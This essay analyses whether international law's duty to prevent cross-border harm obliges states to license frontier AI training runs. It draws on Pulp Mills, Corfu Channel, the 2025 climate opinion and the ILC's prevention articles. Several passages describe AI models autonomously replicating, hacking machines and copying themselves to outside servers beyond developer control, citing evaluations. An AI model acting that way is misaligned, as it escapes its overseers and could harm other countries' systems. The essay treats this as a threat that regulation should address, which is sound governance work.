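# Does a state's duty to prevent AI harm require it to license frontier training runs?

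## The question and the terms it uses

International law requires every state to take care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. Lawyers call this the prevention duty and judge compliance by due diligence, a standard of care based on a state's effort and not only on the outcome. The standard developed through disputes over warships, smelter fumes and river pollution, and is now central to international environmental law. A newer question is whether it also governs the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models and, if so, what it would require.

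A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Suppose a company plans one, and its engineers think the finished model might be able to copy itself onto computers in other countries and keep running there. The company's home state has laws on fraud and product safety, but none that requires the company to get permission before it starts the run. The run has not begun and nobody has been harmed. Has the home state already failed in a duty to other states?

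If the duty requires licensing, the state must have a law requiring prior authorization, meaning that an activity may not begin until a public authority has permitted it. Otherwise, the state may choose a lighter rule, such as a duty to report the run or to admit outside auditors. The answer depends largely on how a few legal terms are defined and on which stage of a model's lifecycle the permission would cover.

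### Treaties, custom and courts

The duty to prevent harm falls on states, although a private company often causes the harm. *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014), written for the International Law Association, traces the idea to the Alabama Claims arbitration of 1872, which concerned Britain's failure to stop private parties from supplying warships to one side in the American Civil War. Britain argued that English constitutional law kept it from interfering with private acts, and the tribunal rejected the argument. The tribunal was applying a standard that Britain and the United States had written into a treaty the year before, so the award is a rather narrow precedent. Still, it counts against a state that tries to excuse itself today by saying it has no statute on AI training.

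A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds the states that have consented to it. Customary international law can bind a state that has signed nothing. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists where states follow a general practice and accept it as law, meaning they act from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it.

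This test makes it very hard to argue for licensing on the ground that custom already contains a specific rule on AI training licences. Anyone making that argument would have to show that many states issue such licences in the belief that they must, and a few national statutes would not be enough. The more promising argument is that the prevention duty, which states already accept, requires licensing when applied to this new activity.

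Lawyers look to courts for the content of that duty. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, describes two kinds of work in its public guide. It decides disputes between states, in judgments that bind the parties and cannot be appealed. It also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies, and the body that asked usually decides what to do with the opinion. The Court cannot open a case itself, and it can hear disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. A state that feared the hypothetical training run therefore could not sue the company there, and could sue the company's home state only if that state had agreed, by treaty, declaration or special agreement, to let the Court decide.

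An advisory opinion can still matter because lawyers use the Court's reasoning as evidence of what customary international law requires. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court repeated from its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment that due diligence entails appropriate rules and measures, and vigilance in enforcing them. The dispute over training licences is largely about what counts as "appropriate".

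Both rulings concern the environment, and a model that copies itself onto foreign servers does no obvious environmental damage. A lawyer would have to base the duty on a broader principle, such as the Court's statement in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. French and Stephens doubt that this statement created a single standard for every field. They find that the scope of due diligence, and apparently its content, has diverged across areas of law.

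### Obligations of conduct and of result

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires a proper effort towards one. According to *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, the duty to adopt national policies under the climate treaties is an obligation of result, and the duty to co-operate in developing cleaner technology is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state's best efforts.

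The prevention duty is an obligation of conduct. Drawing on its earlier case law, the Court explained in the climate opinion that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but does not have to succeed in all circumstances. What is reasonable depends on the risk and on what the state can do. So if an escaped model harmed a foreign state, the home state would not have breached the duty if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

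The reverse case, in which a state breaches the duty before any harm occurs, matters more for the hypothetical company because its training run has not begun. French and Stephens say that in human rights law, a state that leaves people exposed to a risk without acting diligently commits a wrong even if the harm never comes. They make this point only about human rights law, and extending it to harm between states needs a separate argument.

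The Court also warned that the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not strict. Licensing illustrates this, because effort is a matter of degree but a state either has a licensing law or does not. If due diligence on frontier AI requires at least prior authorization, a complaining state could prove a breach by showing that the home state has no licensing law. If it requires only a reasonable set of measures, the home state could cite its audits, reporting rules and inspectors in its defense, and a court would have to assess them together.

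### The life of a frontier model

A state can intervene at several points between a company's first plans for a model and the public's first use of it, and what the state can learn differs at each. Before training starts, the company raises money, secures chips, settles on a design, and collects and filters data. At this stage, an authority can examine plans, security arrangements and forecasts, but not the model itself, which does not yet exist.

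The next stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the cost of the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical settings adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. Because of its scale, pre-training is the stage where a state can most easily act through the supply of computing power. The state could also require the company to pause partway through and report.

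In post-training, the company refines the base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternates this with tests until the model meets its specifications. This stage has usually needed less computation than pre-training, but the same report attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to it and to extra computation when the model is used. An authority that approved only the pre-training plan might therefore have approved a much weaker system than the one eventually produced. This is one difficulty with legal thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. After post-training, the authority has a nearly finished model to test.

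Developers then connect the model to other software, including tools that let it act as an agent by browsing the web, writing and running code, and pursuing a goal over many steps. The company's own staff are normally the first to use the result. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A state could demand a safety case before internal deployment, but it would first have to know that the deployment was about to happen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) stresses how little outsiders can see of a system at this stage. A system used only inside a company produces none of the user complaints, press coverage or independent research that a product on sale does.

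Release to outsiders is the most visible point of control. If the company keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can still change or withdraw the model. Neither the company nor the state can reliably recall copies once the weights are published for anyone to download. Many updates after release involve more training, so the stages overlap and recur.

### From disclosure to prohibition

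At whichever stage it acts, a state must also decide how much to demand. The tools below run from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Tool | What the company must do | Everyday example | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information or give it to the authority | A listed company's annual report | Training and release go ahead |
| Notification or registration | Tell the authority about the activity | A café registering with the local council | Training and release go ahead |
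| Audit | Let an independent examiner check its work | An accountant's check of a charity's books | Training and release go ahead |
| Release licence | Get permission before the model leaves the company | A new medicine | Training goes ahead, release waits |
| Training licence | Get permission before the run begins | A building permit | Training waits |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity | The prohibition of leaded petrol | Training stays unlawful |

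The last column shows the main difference between a training licence and the other tools. Under disclosure, notification and audit, a run proceeds unless the authority finds both a reason and a legal power to stop it. Under a licence, the company must first persuade the authority, and the run cannot start while the authority delays or has doubts. If the authority is slow or understaffed, the public bears the risk under the lighter tools and the company bears it under a licence. States can combine the tools and back any of them with fines.

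Most of these options appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). They compare a release licence to the approval of medicines. They concede that requiring permission at the development stage is less common, but give two US examples where research itself creates the risk. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and submit to inspection. Anderljung and colleagues also note that a state could license either the activity or the company that carries it out.

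They endorsed licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and feared that for the models of 2023 it could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that rules might be fixed too early and that regulation might entrench large incumbents. Models have since become far more capable, so whether the burdens are proportionate needs to be reassessed, but the other two concerns remain.

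### Replication capability and the timing of a licence

Replication capability means an AI system's ability to set up and sustain working copies of itself on computers without human help. Researchers define the threshold differently. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the evaluation group METR, used the broader idea of autonomous replication and adaptation, which is the ability to earn money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights on new machines, and change course when a plan fails. METR did not require the system to escape its developer's control, reasoning that someone might leak or steal the weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) set a narrower test, in which the system had to copy itself onto the target machine and run there.

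The choice has legal consequences. A statute that counted only unaided escape would miss a model that cannot get out of a secure data centre but could spread once a thief had put it on the open internet. The working definition above covers that model, however the first copy got out. The ability to spread is no longer hypothetical. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) showed in a test setting that AI agents can break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there.

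A release licence applies only when a model leaves the company, but a model that can replicate itself could do damage before then. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, perhaps in some cases for their whole service life. A release licence would never apply to a system that stayed inside the company. Internal versions can also be more dangerous than released ones. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that comply with any request, can write to experimental code and can start training runs. Permissions like these could help a system copy itself. Kwon and Casper trace the neglect of this stage to product regulation, in which legal duties usually begin when goods reach the market.

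Theft can also happen before release. Anderljung and colleagues give this as a main reason for considering a licence at the development stage. They cite LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023; within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Another reason they give is that the line between development and use is blurred, since companies commonly try models out on staff and paid testers long before launch. A model might also act on its own during testing, when its developers give it tools to find out what it can do. It might copy itself to an outside server before the company has applied for permission to release it.

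These points show that control has to start before release, but not that it has to start before training. An authority that rules on a run in advance has no model to test and must rely on forecasts, which are poor for new capabilities. A state could instead require permission before the first internal use, or set a hold point after pre-training, where the company must stop until the regulator has accepted specified evidence. The risk of theft is the better argument for starting before training, because weights worth stealing exist well before the run ends and the defences around them have to be in place by then. An inspector can also check security before the run starts, and it comes first among the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for a development licence, ahead of incident registers and a risk assessment before each new run.

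## What the Pulp Mills formula asks of a state

The formula for what due diligence requires in practice comes from the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. Argentina had sued Uruguay over two factories on the river that forms their border. Uruguay had licensed both factories and still lost part of the case, which suggests that issuing a licence may not settle a state's duty.

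### Two mills and their permits

In 1975 the two countries signed a treaty on the use of the river and created a joint commission to manage it. A state planning works that might affect the river had to inform the commission, which then had 30 days to decide whether the plan could cause significant damage to the other side. If the commission decided that it could, or reached no decision, the planning state had to notify its neighbour and supply enough technical data for the neighbour to assess the effects. The neighbour had 180 days to respond. If it objected, the two states had a further 180 days to negotiate, after which either could go to the Court.

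A Spanish company, ENCE, and a Finnish one, Botnia, each planned a mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. ENCE's subsidiary gave the Uruguayan authorities an environmental impact assessment in July 2002. The commission asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again the following April, but received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay granted ENCE's mill an initial environmental authorization in October 2003. Botnia applied in March 2004 and received the same kind of authorization in February 2005. More permits followed for clearing the site, a port, a chimney, the foundations and the use of river water, and in November 2007 Uruguay allowed Botnia's mill to start operating. ENCE had abandoned its site in 2006, so Botnia's mill was the only one built. Payne's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) describes it as one of the largest in the world.

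Argentina brought its case in May 2006, when construction was under way. It complained that Uruguay had bypassed the treaty's procedure and that the mill would pollute the river. The Court treated the duty to follow the procedure and the duty to prevent pollution as separate, so a state could breach one while complying with the other.

### A breach of procedure and no breach of substance

The International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Uruguay should have informed the commission before it granted the initial authorizations. The companies had told the commission about their plans, but the Court held that this could not replace information from Uruguay, because the duty to inform was the state's. Uruguay also sent Argentina the full impact assessments only after it had issued the authorizations, and it allowed building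 to begin while the two governments were still negotiating. The Court rejected Uruguay's argument that the early work was only preparatory, because that work included foundations, which are part of a mill.

By analogy, if a state had a duty to notify other states of a planned training run, the company's own publications about the run would not fulfill its home state's duty. The analogy is limited because Uruguay's detailed timetable came from a treaty, and no such treaty exists for AI.

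Argentina also claimed that Uruguay could not build until the Court had ruled. The Court found no such rule in the treaty. Once the negotiations had failed, in early 2006, Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk, and the Court said it had no power to decide in the last resort whether a project should be authorized. Argentina therefore had a right to be told about the project and to be heard, but not to veto it. States that objected to another state's frontier training run would be in much the same position, and probably a weaker one without a treaty.

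Argentina did worse on its pollution claim. It argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach and so required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. The Court answered that precaution may be relevant to interpreting and applying the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove the facts it alleged, although the Court expected Uruguay to co-operate by producing evidence it held.

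The Court then examined the mill's discharges one substance at a time. Argentina did not dispute that about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus entered the river each year, about 15 of them from the mill. Neither the commission nor Argentina had set a limit for phosphorus, so the Court used the limits in Uruguay's decree. The mill's discharge averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, below the permitted 5. Phosphorus in the river as a whole exceeded Uruguay's water quality standard. But the Court found no breach, because phosphorus levels had been high before the mill opened, the mill's contribution was insignificant, and Uruguay was taking steps to compensate for it.

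In January 2008, one reading of the mill's discharge showed 13 milligrams per litre of adsorbable organic halogens, the usual measure of chlorinated waste from pulp mills. The permit allowed 6. The Court had no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode. Argentina also failed to link the mill to an algal bloom in 2009 or to the dioxins its scientists had found in a fish. The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations.

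Argentina got very little from its partial victory. It had asked the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, compensate Argentina for losses in tourism and farming, and guarantee that it would respect the procedure in future. The Court refused all three requests and said that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction. Dismantling the mill would not have been an appropriate remedy, since Uruguay had been free to build once the talks were over and had breached no substantive duty. The mill kept running, and Uruguay was still obliged to monitor it.

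Two features of the case would trouble a state worried about a neighbour's training run. The Court declined to order interim measures and gave judgment nearly four years after Argentina applied, whereas a training run takes weeks or months. The substantive claim also depended on measurements. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge remarked that he was inclined to dwell more on legal principles than on chemical substances. A court hearing a case about replication capability might have to rely more on principles, because researchers have not agreed on a threshold for it, let alone on a limit comparable to 5 milligrams of phosphorus per litre.

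### Questions to put to a government

Under the formula in paragraph 197 of the Pulp Mills judgment, due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, enforce them with a certain level of vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. Each element can be turned into a question for a government that hosts AI developers.

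**Which rule binds this company, and does it address this risk?** Uruguay could cite a water quality decree with numerical limits and the conditions in Botnia's permit, which required the mill to meet the commission's standards and use the best available techniques in a European reference document for the paper industry. The Court counted permit conditions among the rules, so a state does not need to put every detail in a statute. A government whose only relevant laws concern fraud and product safety would struggle to name a rule that requires the developer to protect its model weights, or one that requires testing for replication capability and sets out what must happen if the test goes badly.

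The phosphorus ruling shows that a court may hold a state to its own standard when no shared one exists. Critics can therefore judge a state by any limits it has set for AI developers. A state without such limits avoids that comparison but has to defend the absence of rules as "appropriate".

**How would the government find out that the company had broken the rule?** Uruguay's environment directorate began sampling the river more than a year before the mill opened. It ran 16 monitoring sites, while Botnia ran four of its own and reported the results. This record made it easier for the Court to treat the halogen reading as an isolated event. The formula requires only "a certain level" of vigilance, so a single violation by a company does not show that the state was careless. For AI, a government would need some way to see what happens inside a developer without relying entirely on the company's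 own reports, because outsiders can see very little there, as Kwon and Casper stress.

The formula requires a state to exercise administrative control over operators, which means more than the power to prosecute them after the event. The Uruguayan authorities approved Botnia's project in stages and attached conditions along the way. Their impact study accepted the extra phosphorus only if something compensated for it, and in 2008 Botnia agreed with the state water agency on treating the town's sewage to reduce phosphorus from that source. An AI regulator with comparable authority could require a company to change its plans, supply data or fix a weakness while work continued. The formula covers public as well as private operators, so a law that regulated commercial developers but exempted a military or national laboratory with equally large training runs would leave part of the duty unmet.

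In Pulp Mills, the Court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border. The Court also held that a state that omits the assessment has not exercised due diligence. The assessment must come before the project is carried out, and monitoring must continue, where necessary, throughout the project's life. International law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides this in its legislation or when authorizing the project, taking into account the project's size and likely harm.

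The duty to assess is the part of the case that comes closest to a duty that applies before training. If it carries over to AI, somebody must examine the cross-border risks of a frontier run before the run starts. But that is different from having to ask permission for the run. Uruguay already required permission for the mills, and nobody in the case disputed that it should.

### From a river treaty to customary law

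The words "appropriate rules" came from Article 41 of the river treaty, in which Argentina and Uruguay had promised to protect the river by prescribing appropriate rules and adopting appropriate measures. (The published English translation leaves out "adopting appropriate", and the Court restored the words from the Spanish original.) These rules had to accord with applicable international agreements and, where relevant, be in keeping with the guidelines of international technical bodies. The Court was explaining what this promise required. It could not have gone much further, because it had jurisdiction only over disputes about the river treaty and an earlier boundary treaty. It declined to decide whether Uruguay had complied with conventions on wetlands, biodiversity and persistent pollutants.

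An opponent of AI licensing can fairly object that paragraph 197 interprets a bargain between two countries about one river, but that objection is weaker now than it was in 2010. Even then, the International Court of Justice described the prevention of harm as a customary rule, and it based the duty to assess environmental impact on general international law as well as on the treaty. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, count the treatment of due diligence and impact assessment among the judgment's important and welcome clarifications. In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court said that the principle behind the assessment duty applies generally to proposed activities that may do significant harm across a border, not only to industrial ones.

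The largest step came in the climate opinion of July 2025, where the Court quoted the Pulp Mills formula in describing a customary duty that binds states whether or not they have signed any relevant treaty. It also adopted a fuller version from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which requires a state to set up a national system, including legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and to exercise enough vigilance to make it work. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. A government would now find it hard to argue that the formula applies only to the River Uruguay.

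The Court applied the prevention duty to global environmental problems, rejecting some states' argument in those proceedings that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as a factory polluting a shared river. Its reasoning helps the case for applying the duty to AI, because a model that spread over the internet could do damage in dozens of countries, none of which border the state where the company trained it.

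All of these steps, however, stayed within environmental law, which does not cover a hospital's computer network. There is some evidence that the standard of care applies more widely. In the climate opinion, the Court relied on its 2007 judgment about Serbia's duty to prevent genocide to explain due diligence, and cited its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran on the regulation of private actors. The Court seems willing to use the same meaning of diligence in different fields once a state has a duty to be diligent. But treaties had already imposed that duty in the genocide and embassy cases, whereas a lawyer would first have to identify such a duty for AI.

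### How risk and knowledge raise the standard

What counts as appropriate depends on the danger. In the climate opinion, the Court said that the required conduct becomes more demanding as harm becomes more probable and more serious. The law of the sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber had similarly said in 2011 that riskier activities call for more care. The Court told states to assess the probability and severity of harm together, so an unlikely event can require a good deal of care if it would be catastrophic.

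The Court described the standard for greenhouse gases as "stringent" and called for heightened vigilance. It justified the stringent standard on the ground that the risk to the climate was "indisputably established" by well-developed science, and it treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available statement of that science. Knowledge about AI risk is less settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues for a strong duty to regulate AI but accepts that scientists have reached no consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A stringent standard for frontier AI would therefore have to rest mainly on how severe the harm might be, and a court may be less comfortable with that than with a standard based on both severity and probability.

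The Court also said that a state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. Lack of knowledge can excuse a failure to act if the state lacks the means to obtain or use that information, but few governments that host frontier developers could use this excuse, because they have access to the companies, the specialists and the money. The duty to seek information may be the opinion's most practical consequence for AI. A government cannot investigate the risk of a training run it has never heard of, so a state with frontier developers needs some way to learn about their largest runs. Either a notification rule or a licence would provide this, but the duty does not by itself require a licence.

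New knowledge and new protective technology can raise the standard again. Rules that were defensible in 2023 may no longer be, now that AI agents have replicated models in tests. Where a readily available technique can address a risk, the Court expects states to use it, although the cost may affect what is reasonable to ask of a particular state. If good methods of securing model weights exist and companies can afford them, a government that leaves their use to each company's discretion will need to justify that choice.

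The standard also depends on each state's circumstances. Under the climate opinion, states with developed economies and strong institutions must do more, and a state's duty grows as its capacity grows. For AI, this puts most of the burden on the few countries where companies train frontier models. A smaller country that only hosts a data centre might have far less expertise and so owe less, but limited means do not justify a general exemption or undue delay.

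The Court was fairly direct that states must regulate public and private operators, and must monitor and enforce the rules effectively. A state that fails to regulate is responsible for its own omission, so a complaining state does not have to show that a private company acted on the government's behalf. The home state of the hypothetical company in the previous section therefore could not defend itself by saying that the company was private and that no official took part in the training, because the complaint would be about the state's failure to make rules.

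The opinion does not list the rules a state must have. For the climate, the Court described regulatory mechanisms by their purpose, which is to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, rather than by their legal form. The equivalent for AI would be rules designed to keep a dangerous model from harming other countries. A licensing scheme could meet that description, but several lighter schemes could too, at least on paper.

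Granting a licence can even count against a state. The Court listed the granting of fossil fuel exploration licences among the conduct that may amount to a wrongful failure to protect the climate. Uruguay likewise breached its procedural obligations largely by issuing permits too early. When a government approves a frontier training run, other states can examine that decision, including the evidence the government had and the warnings it set aside. Licensing therefore makes it easier to prove either diligence or negligence, depending on how carefully the regulator reviews applications.

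### Whether the duty reaches AI training

The broadest foundation for a duty on AI is the Corfu Channel rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In Pulp Mills, the Court treated this rule as the source of the prevention principle. The rule is not specific to the environment. In Corfu Channel the harm came from naval mines, and the Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid them. This helps with AI because it may be unclear whether an engineer, a thief or the model itself set off the harmful copying. International law does not recognise a model as a legal person, but the complaint would be about what the home state allowed on its territory.

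The duty in Corfu Channel is harder to apply before training because it covers only what a state knowingly allows. Albania must have known about the minefield already in its waters, but before a training run begins, there is no dangerous model to know about. Corfu Channel fits best where officials have learned that a particular developer's model is attacking foreign computers and do nothing. For the period before training, a lawyer would do better to rely on the Court's later version of the prevention duty, which applies when there is a risk of harm.

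In the climate opinion's version, the duty requires a risk of significant harm, but it can arise before any harm has happened. Most of what AI does abroad would fall below this threshold. A few unauthorised copies of a model on rented servers would cost the servers' owners some money and annoy them. If the copies disabled a power grid or a hospital system, the harm would plainly be significant. The phosphorus figures in Pulp Mills, about 15 tonnes out of 19,000, show how a claim can fail when the contribution at issue is a small share of a large problem. Climate change raises the same difficulty on a global scale, and the Court answered it by telling states to consider cumulative effects. A frontier training run is simpler in this respect because one company in one country carries it out. If the resulting model caused a disaster, a court would not have to divide the blame among all the world's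 states.

Foreseeability is easier to show for AI in general than for a particular run. The Court assesses risk by the probability or foreseeability of harm and by its severity. Governments have read expert warnings and seen models replicate in tests, and the security incidents of 2026 make a claim of ignorance even less believable. But because forecasts of new capabilities are poor, a state might argue that the risk of its next run was speculative. The counter-argument is that the prevention duty concerns activities that carry a risk, and developers plan frontier runs to exceed the capabilities of existing models. If existing models can already replicate in a test, it is foreseeable that a stronger one could do it better.

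The argument is hardest to make for digital harm. The classic cases involve fumes, mines and polluted water, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. In Pulp Mills the Court refused to consider noise, visual pollution and bad smells because the river treaty did not cover them, so the refusal is little guide to how the law treats intangible harm in general.

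AI training is a physical activity that takes place in data centres, and a model that shut down a foreign water plant would have physical effects, though indirectly, through software. The case for applying the prevention duty to such harm is reasonably strong. It is weaker where a model only steals data, corrupts records or drains bank accounts, and weakest for harms such as propaganda, where states disagree about whether any right has been infringed. A statute meant to fulfil the duty should therefore address physical harm first, since that is where other states could most easily object to the lack of a statute.

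### The dispute over a general duty

Writers on cyber operations have argued about this gap for years, and their disagreement carries over to AI. Neil McDonald, in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), denies that there is a general principle of due diligence for judging a state's conduct. On his account, whether a state must be diligent, and how diligent, depends on the particular rule in question. If he is right, someone who says that a state must license training runs "because of due diligence" still needs to name the rule that obliges the state to prevent this kind of harm.

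In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue that a patchwork of existing obligations already applies to cyberspace by default. It includes the Corfu Channel duty, the no-harm principle and human rights law, each of which requires states to take reasonable steps against certain harms. They think the search for a single cyber-specific rule has produced an all-or-nothing debate, in which states owe nothing online unless they have agreed to a new duty. By the same reasoning, existing duties would cover AI without a special rule, unless states had excluded it.

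The two positions are closer than they look, because Coco and de Souza Dias do not need a free-standing duty of due diligence, and McDonald does not claim that states may ignore harm to their neighbours. The Court's method fits McDonald's description quite well. In Pulp Mills it derived the duty of diligence from Article 41, and in the climate opinion it called due diligence the standard of conduct for the duty to prevent environmental harm. The disagreement that matters for AI is about who must produce the evidence. If general rules apply to new technology by default, a government that denies any duty must explain why AI is an exception. If each field needs its own support in state practice, advocates of the duty must find that practice, and there is little of it so far for AI training.

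The default view is more persuasive for severe physical harm. The prevention principle developed through cases about different activities, and the Court did not require a separate custom for each factory or fuel. It would be odd if a state had to stop fumes from crossing its border but could ignore software, trained on its territory, that it had good reason to think would disable its neighbour's hospitals. McDonald's caution is more persuasive for purely digital harm, because governments have often preferred to describe restraint there as a voluntary norm, and it is hard to say that they have also accepted a binding duty.

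Druzin and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by relying on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity threatens significant and possibly irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps to protect people. Because experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, and because the harm would be so great, they conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI development to reduce that risk.

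The right to life protects people against death from any source, so the human rights argument does not depend on calling a computer network part of the environment. It also suits the period before training, since, on French and Stephens's reading, a state can breach human rights law before any harm occurs. But human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and a claim on behalf of people abroad would need a further argument. A government's duty to its own population could lead it to adopt the same rules, though another state might have more trouble enforcing that duty.

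Precaution is the weaker element, although the Court gave it a larger role in 2025 than in 2010. In the climate opinion, the Court accepted that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk, and that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. But it treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying existing duties, not as a separate obligation to eliminate every conceivable danger. A plausible indication also requires more than a probability above zero. Many activities could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and a rule that forbade states to tolerate any of them would be unworkable. The case for precaution in AI is stronger when it relies on specific evidence, such as tests in which models copy themselves, than when it relies on the mere possibility of extinction.

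Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which the Court quoted, refers to "cost-effective measures". Precaution can therefore require a government not to wait for proof before acting on AI, but the government may still weigh the cost of each measure against the protection it gives. After Pulp Mills, another state also cannot rely on precaution to make the government prove in court that a training run is safe. A domestic licensing law could require the company to prove this, which is more than the Court required of Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must take regulatory action against the threat. A government could accept that conclusion and respond with compulsory testing and inspectors, while still letting companies begin a run without permission.

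## Whether appropriate rules must include prior authorization

Under Article 6 of the International Law Commission's influential *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state must require prior authorization for any activity that carries a risk of significant harm to other states. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts to codify international law and help develop it. A government that relied on testing and inspectors but let companies begin training runs without permission would not meet the Article 6 standard. It is open to doubt whether Article 6 binds states or covers AI, but if it did both, the home state of a frontier developer would need a licensing law.

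### What Article 6 requires

The article covers the risky activity itself, any major change to it, and any plan that would turn a harmless activity into a risky one. In its commentary, the International Law Commission defines authorization as "granting permission by governmental authorities" and leaves the form to each state. A permit for a single run could qualify, and one licence for a company's whole training programme probably could too. A company's notice could not qualify if the agency files it without answering, because no governmental authority has granted permission. A law that treated the agency's silence after 60 days as consent would be a borderline case.

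The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission judges the risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a company could not escape the rule by sincerely believing its model was safe.

A change is major if it may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. The Commission's examples include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. By analogy, a developer with permission for one run would need new permission before doubling the computation or training the model to break into computers. An authority would then be less likely to approve a pre-training plan and later find that post-training had produced a much stronger system.

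Article 6 also applies to activities that began before the state adopted the rule. The Commission accepts that operators may need time to comply and lets the state decide whether work stops in the meantime. The Commission assumes that a state that refuses permission will stop the activity. A state that followed this model for AI could not exempt a training run merely because it began before the statute took effect.

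The last paragraph of the article requires a state to take appropriate action when an operator fails to conform to "the terms of the authorization", and to end the authorization where necessary (final wording, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2001). The article sets no fines or other penalties. Closing a factory usually ends its emissions, but a developer that lost its licence halfway through a training run would still hold the partly trained weights, so an AI statute would also need a rule about those.

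Article 7 also requires the state to base its authorization decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to suffer it, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides. Those countries can ask for consultations but have no veto. The state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security.

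This procedure suits a factory near a border, but a model that spread over the internet could affect almost any country, and the six-month wait could last longer than the training run. A government might therefore accept Article 6 for AI but reject Article 8. A court that treated the articles as a package would place a heavy burden on the few states that host frontier developers.

### Objections during the drafting

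The International Law Commission began work on the subject in 1978, and some of its members never liked the authorization rule. They objected that it interfered in states' domestic affairs (International Law Commission, 1993). They also thought it unnecessary, because states knew they would be the first to suffer from an accident and so already controlled dangerous activities.

Julio Barboza, the special rapporteur preparing the drafts, replied that the activities could affect another state's rights and that it would be little comfort to a neighbour that both countries had suffered. He added that a state might put a dangerous plant near a border, exposing its neighbour to more of the risk than itself. Many members supported the rule, although it seemed obvious at first glance.

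Barboza's point about borders does not carry over to AI, since a model that copies itself over the internet could do harm in its home country as easily as abroad. But the home state may still accept a risk that other countries would refuse, because it gains tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military advantage from a frontier run.

Other members raised more technical complaints. Some found the concept of risk so broad that a state could not tell what it was agreeing to license, and wanted the Commission to identify classes of activity. One noted that the draft had no provision for withdrawing a permit. The Commission addressed withdrawal in 2001 but declined to list activities, reasoning that any list would be incomplete and that new technology would soon make it out of date. The articles can therefore apply to technologies that nobody had in mind in 2001, but they remain vague, and a developer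 could fairly ask how it was supposed to know that its training run needed a permit.

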